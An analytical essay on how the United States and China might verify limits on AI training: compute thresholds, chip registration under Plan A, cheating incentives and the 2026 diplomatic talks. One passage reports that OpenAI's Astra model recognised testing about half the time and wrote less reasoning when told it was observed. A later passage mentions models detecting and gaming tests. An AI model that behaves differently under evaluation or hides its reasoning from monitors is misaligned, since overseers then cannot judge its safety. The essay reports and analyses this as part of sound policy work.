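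A more modest version of the claim is that better tools would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely, as David (in Somerville) (2026) expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He points out that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on and serve customers while training stayed paused. He says he is no expert and relied heavily on AI agents for his research, but the reasoning is easy to check. A government that would never close its data centres might still accept restrictions on what they do.

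Trustworthy evidence would also matter if both sides wanted to slow down but neither dared to go first. AI companies are in roughly this position, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). A company that delays a model risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) uses game theory to argue that a slowdown by one country alone wouldn't work either. Verification could then change what governments do, because each would know that the other had slowed down too.

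### Daley's argument: more assurance can expose more

In his August 2026 War on the Rocks article on the test ban, Mark Daley imagines a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI without either surprising the other.

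Daley argues that even with better privacy technology, solving one verification problem can make another worse. A private proof can hide the contents of a training run, but a series of proofs may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst who combined these with satellite pictures, hiring data and published papers might work out when the next model was due. Better AI would make such inferences easier, even from reports the verifier had stored years earlier.

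One remedy would be to issue a single combined verdict at the end of each month, whatever had happened in the meantime. Suppose the threshold were $10^{26}$ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5}\times 4\times10^{14}}=2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

The verifier might therefore learn of an undeclared run only after it had finished. Daily verdicts would give earlier warning, but they would also reveal more about the laboratory's schedule.

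Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state. He doesn't estimate how valuable the remaining pattern would be to a rival, but a list of dates is worth much less than a set of weights, and a government might accept disclosing the dates to get a deal it wanted.

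His point about doubt is harder to answer with engineering. Every method leaves some uncertainty, and governments have to decide how much they can accept, as they did in 1963. Domestic opponents of a deal can always point to that uncertainty and demand more inspections.

Daley also warns that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the country behind would welcome advance notice of its rival's training runs, but the leader would have little reason to give it. Coe and Vaynman find that perfect monitoring always makes a deal available, but they assume that the two sides together would save something by avoiding an arms race. A government that expects to win the race permanently may not see any savings in avoiding it.

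### Obstacles that privacy tools don't remove

Some advocates of a slowdown think existing methods would be enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work beside employees in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. But inspectors who question researchers all day will learn their methods, a problem the article underestimates. Governments could still decide to accept that loss of secrecy, so whether secrecy prevents an agreement depends partly on how much they want one.

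Hidden data centres would also remain a problem. The podcast's host suggested to Fist that a state might train a model in an underground military base.

Better privacy wouldn't improve the tests themselves. OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. 80,000 Hours is arguing for outside control of AI companies, so it has chosen a striking case.

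States would also have to agree on what to measure. Fist and Khan's group wants thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Daley gives the example of counting the operations in a training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

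Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, each company would log every job with its GPU-hours and type of work. They acknowledge that these logs alone wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that meant a site with 100,000 H100s could hide 6% of its chips, those chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about six months. Somebody also has to decide which research makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen propose a dividing line, but cryptographic proofs can't show whether it is in the right place.

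The United States might not need an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily losing its lead. This forecast of how Chinese companies would respond is untested, but an American government that believed it would have less reason to accept Chinese inspectors, even if the inspections protected American secrets.

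### Plan A: register the chips and inspect the data centres

Plan A, also known as *AI 2040*, is a proposed deal between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who helped write it, want to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to the notes for Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast on which they were guests. The plan relies mainly on knowing where all the AI chips are. The table lists rules from *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay defending them, and adds what each rule might reveal.

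| Rule | What the other country might learn or gain | Could privacy technology help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories register and accept inspections | Output, and perhaps manufacturing methods | A little |
| Buyers register, accept inspections and need permission to resell | Who owns how many chips | Hardly |
| Data centres register and prove they are secure against cyberattack | Where they are and how they are defended | A little |
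| Sites that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs | The pace of development | No, because publication is the purpose |
| Those sites prove that they run the code they claim to run | Code and weights | Yes, a great deal |
| Eventually, either country can halt the chips at any time | A way to shut down its rival's AI | No |

Most of the plan could therefore start without better privacy technology. Nvidia is already taking small steps of this kind to support American export controls. Its monitoring software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company plans to inspect sites after delivery to check that exported chips are where they should be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

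Critics have called Plan A's rules Orwellian and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them. This is a fair answer to worries about domestic surveillance, but it doesn't address the international problem, because no foreign rival inspects American pharmacies or can stop their work.

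The rule that chips can be shut down remotely is probably the hardest to accept. China objected to the possibility of a remote shutdown function in the H20, and Plan A would deliberately give both countries one. An attacker who stole the keys could stop computers across a country. Each government would also have to trust its rival to use the switch only if the deal broke down. The podcast notes mention "mutually assured compute destruction" and American data centres in Mongolia, presumably so that each side could reach the other's chips in a crisis. Such threats might deter cheating, but better privacy technology would not make them more acceptable.

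For now, the plan does not cover ordinary computers. The largest successful training run on widely scattered chips has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for a state to use secretly. The plan would limit production of consumer chips or redesign them if output were heading for about twice its present level. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, several years before the plan's target date.

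After 2030, Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most such models are Chinese, so this rule would mainly affect China. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the rule would be a real loss of freedom, but suggests that by then companies may no longer want to give away models that cost billions of dollars to train.

Under the plan, inspectors would first confirm that chips run only permitted models, and would verify training later. Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the effort into the first step in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. That step alone could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allowed some training would also need the second step, which is technically harder.

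### Three deals with the secrecy problem solved

Suppose both governments completely trusted a machine that could read any record at a declared site but would release only the answer to an agreed question. If inadequate privacy technology is the binding constraint, agreements should soon follow. How plausible this is depends on the agreement.

#### Notice of large training runs

The machine would add up the operations in each run and report whether any undeclared run had passed the threshold. This would solve most of the problem at declared sites without anyone having to reveal weights, data or methods. The notice would still reveal, as intended, that a large run was coming.

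A developer might split a run into several smaller ones, or spread it across companies and countries. If all the sites were declared, the machine could track the weights from one run to the next, and the negotiators would need a rule for adding the parts together. Hidden sites would remain a problem, but a state that failed to detect one would lose only its early warning. It would have kept developing AI in the meantime and might be able to catch up.

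The claim that better privacy technology would make an agreement possible comes closest to being true for this deal. Two governments that feared surprise and doubted that a lead would last might sign once their secrets could be protected. They might even sign before then, relying on power meters and a simple declaration, if they could tolerate more uncertainty.

#### A cap on training

A cap is harder because cheating pays better. A state that secretly trains a larger model gets ahead of a rival that is holding itself back. If the cost of an attempt is small enough to ignore, Coe and Vaynman's condition for keeping a deal becomes

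$$\tau_{\min}=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{W-V}{S}-1\right).$$

Suppose an attempt to cheat has a 20% chance of succeeding within one period, so $\lambda=0.2$. Monitoring has to reveal an attempt 25% of the time if successful cheating gains twice as much as the deal saves, and 75% of the time if it gains four times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same evidence might be enough for a notice and too little for a cap. If inspectors had only an even chance of finding a hidden data centre, the perfect machine at the declared sites wouldn't raise that chance to 75%.

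Progress in algorithms would also weaken the cap. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halved every year. A limit of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to $1.25\times10^{25}$ after three years to hold abilities steady. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take 289 days to reach the original limit but only 36 days to reach the new one. As the limit fell, the verifier would have to detect smaller sites and find them sooner.

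Privacy technology would still greatly reduce the cost of an agreement. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a data centre with 100,000 of them contains $4 billion worth of chips. With this technology, the chips could keep working under a cap. Without it, a cautious verifier might want them switched off, and few governments would agree to that unless they were already very frightened of AI.

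The negotiators would still have to decide how much training to allow. The leading country would want a cap high enough to permit its next model, and the country behind would want time to catch up before any cap took effect. They might disagree about this even if each knew exactly how much training the other was doing.

#### A ban on unapproved models

The machine could check that every running model is on an approved list, which enclaves and FlashProve can already partly do. Someone would still have to decide which models to approve.

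China has some of the institutions for this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a flexible system of mandatory registration and testing, built over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. But approval in one country needn't mean approval in the other. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which no American regulator would test for. An international list would need a common standard, presumably for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tests that a model can't detect and game.

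Each government could also suspect the other of failing its models for commercial reasons. A neutral body might run the tests, but both sides would have to accept its judgement on products worth billions of dollars. People could also keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step when they met at the White House in late September 2026. They agreed to hold talks and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

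On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He hoped the talks would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Better privacy technology would not remove that objection, because it is to the limits themselves.

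Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting, but announced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology only days before, and that China was threatening to retaliate. Fist and Khan's group recommends both extending the American lead over China and preparing for cooperation, arguing that a larger lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. The Shenzhen meeting suggests that the two aims can also conflict.

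Bessent told CNBC after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and no autonomous AI in major military actions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These are statements of principle. Neither leader appears to have proposed that inspectors verify that a human had made a military decision, which would be very hard to do.

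As of December 2026, neither government seems to have said publicly how it would verify a limit on AI, or that secrecy has kept it from accepting one. Researchers from both countries have discussed verification in much more detail, notably in the Safe AI Forum's paper. The official talks have started with incident alerts and testing methods, which require no access to weights. If the talks lead to better tests, they would help with a ban on unapproved models more than a faster zero-knowledge proof would.
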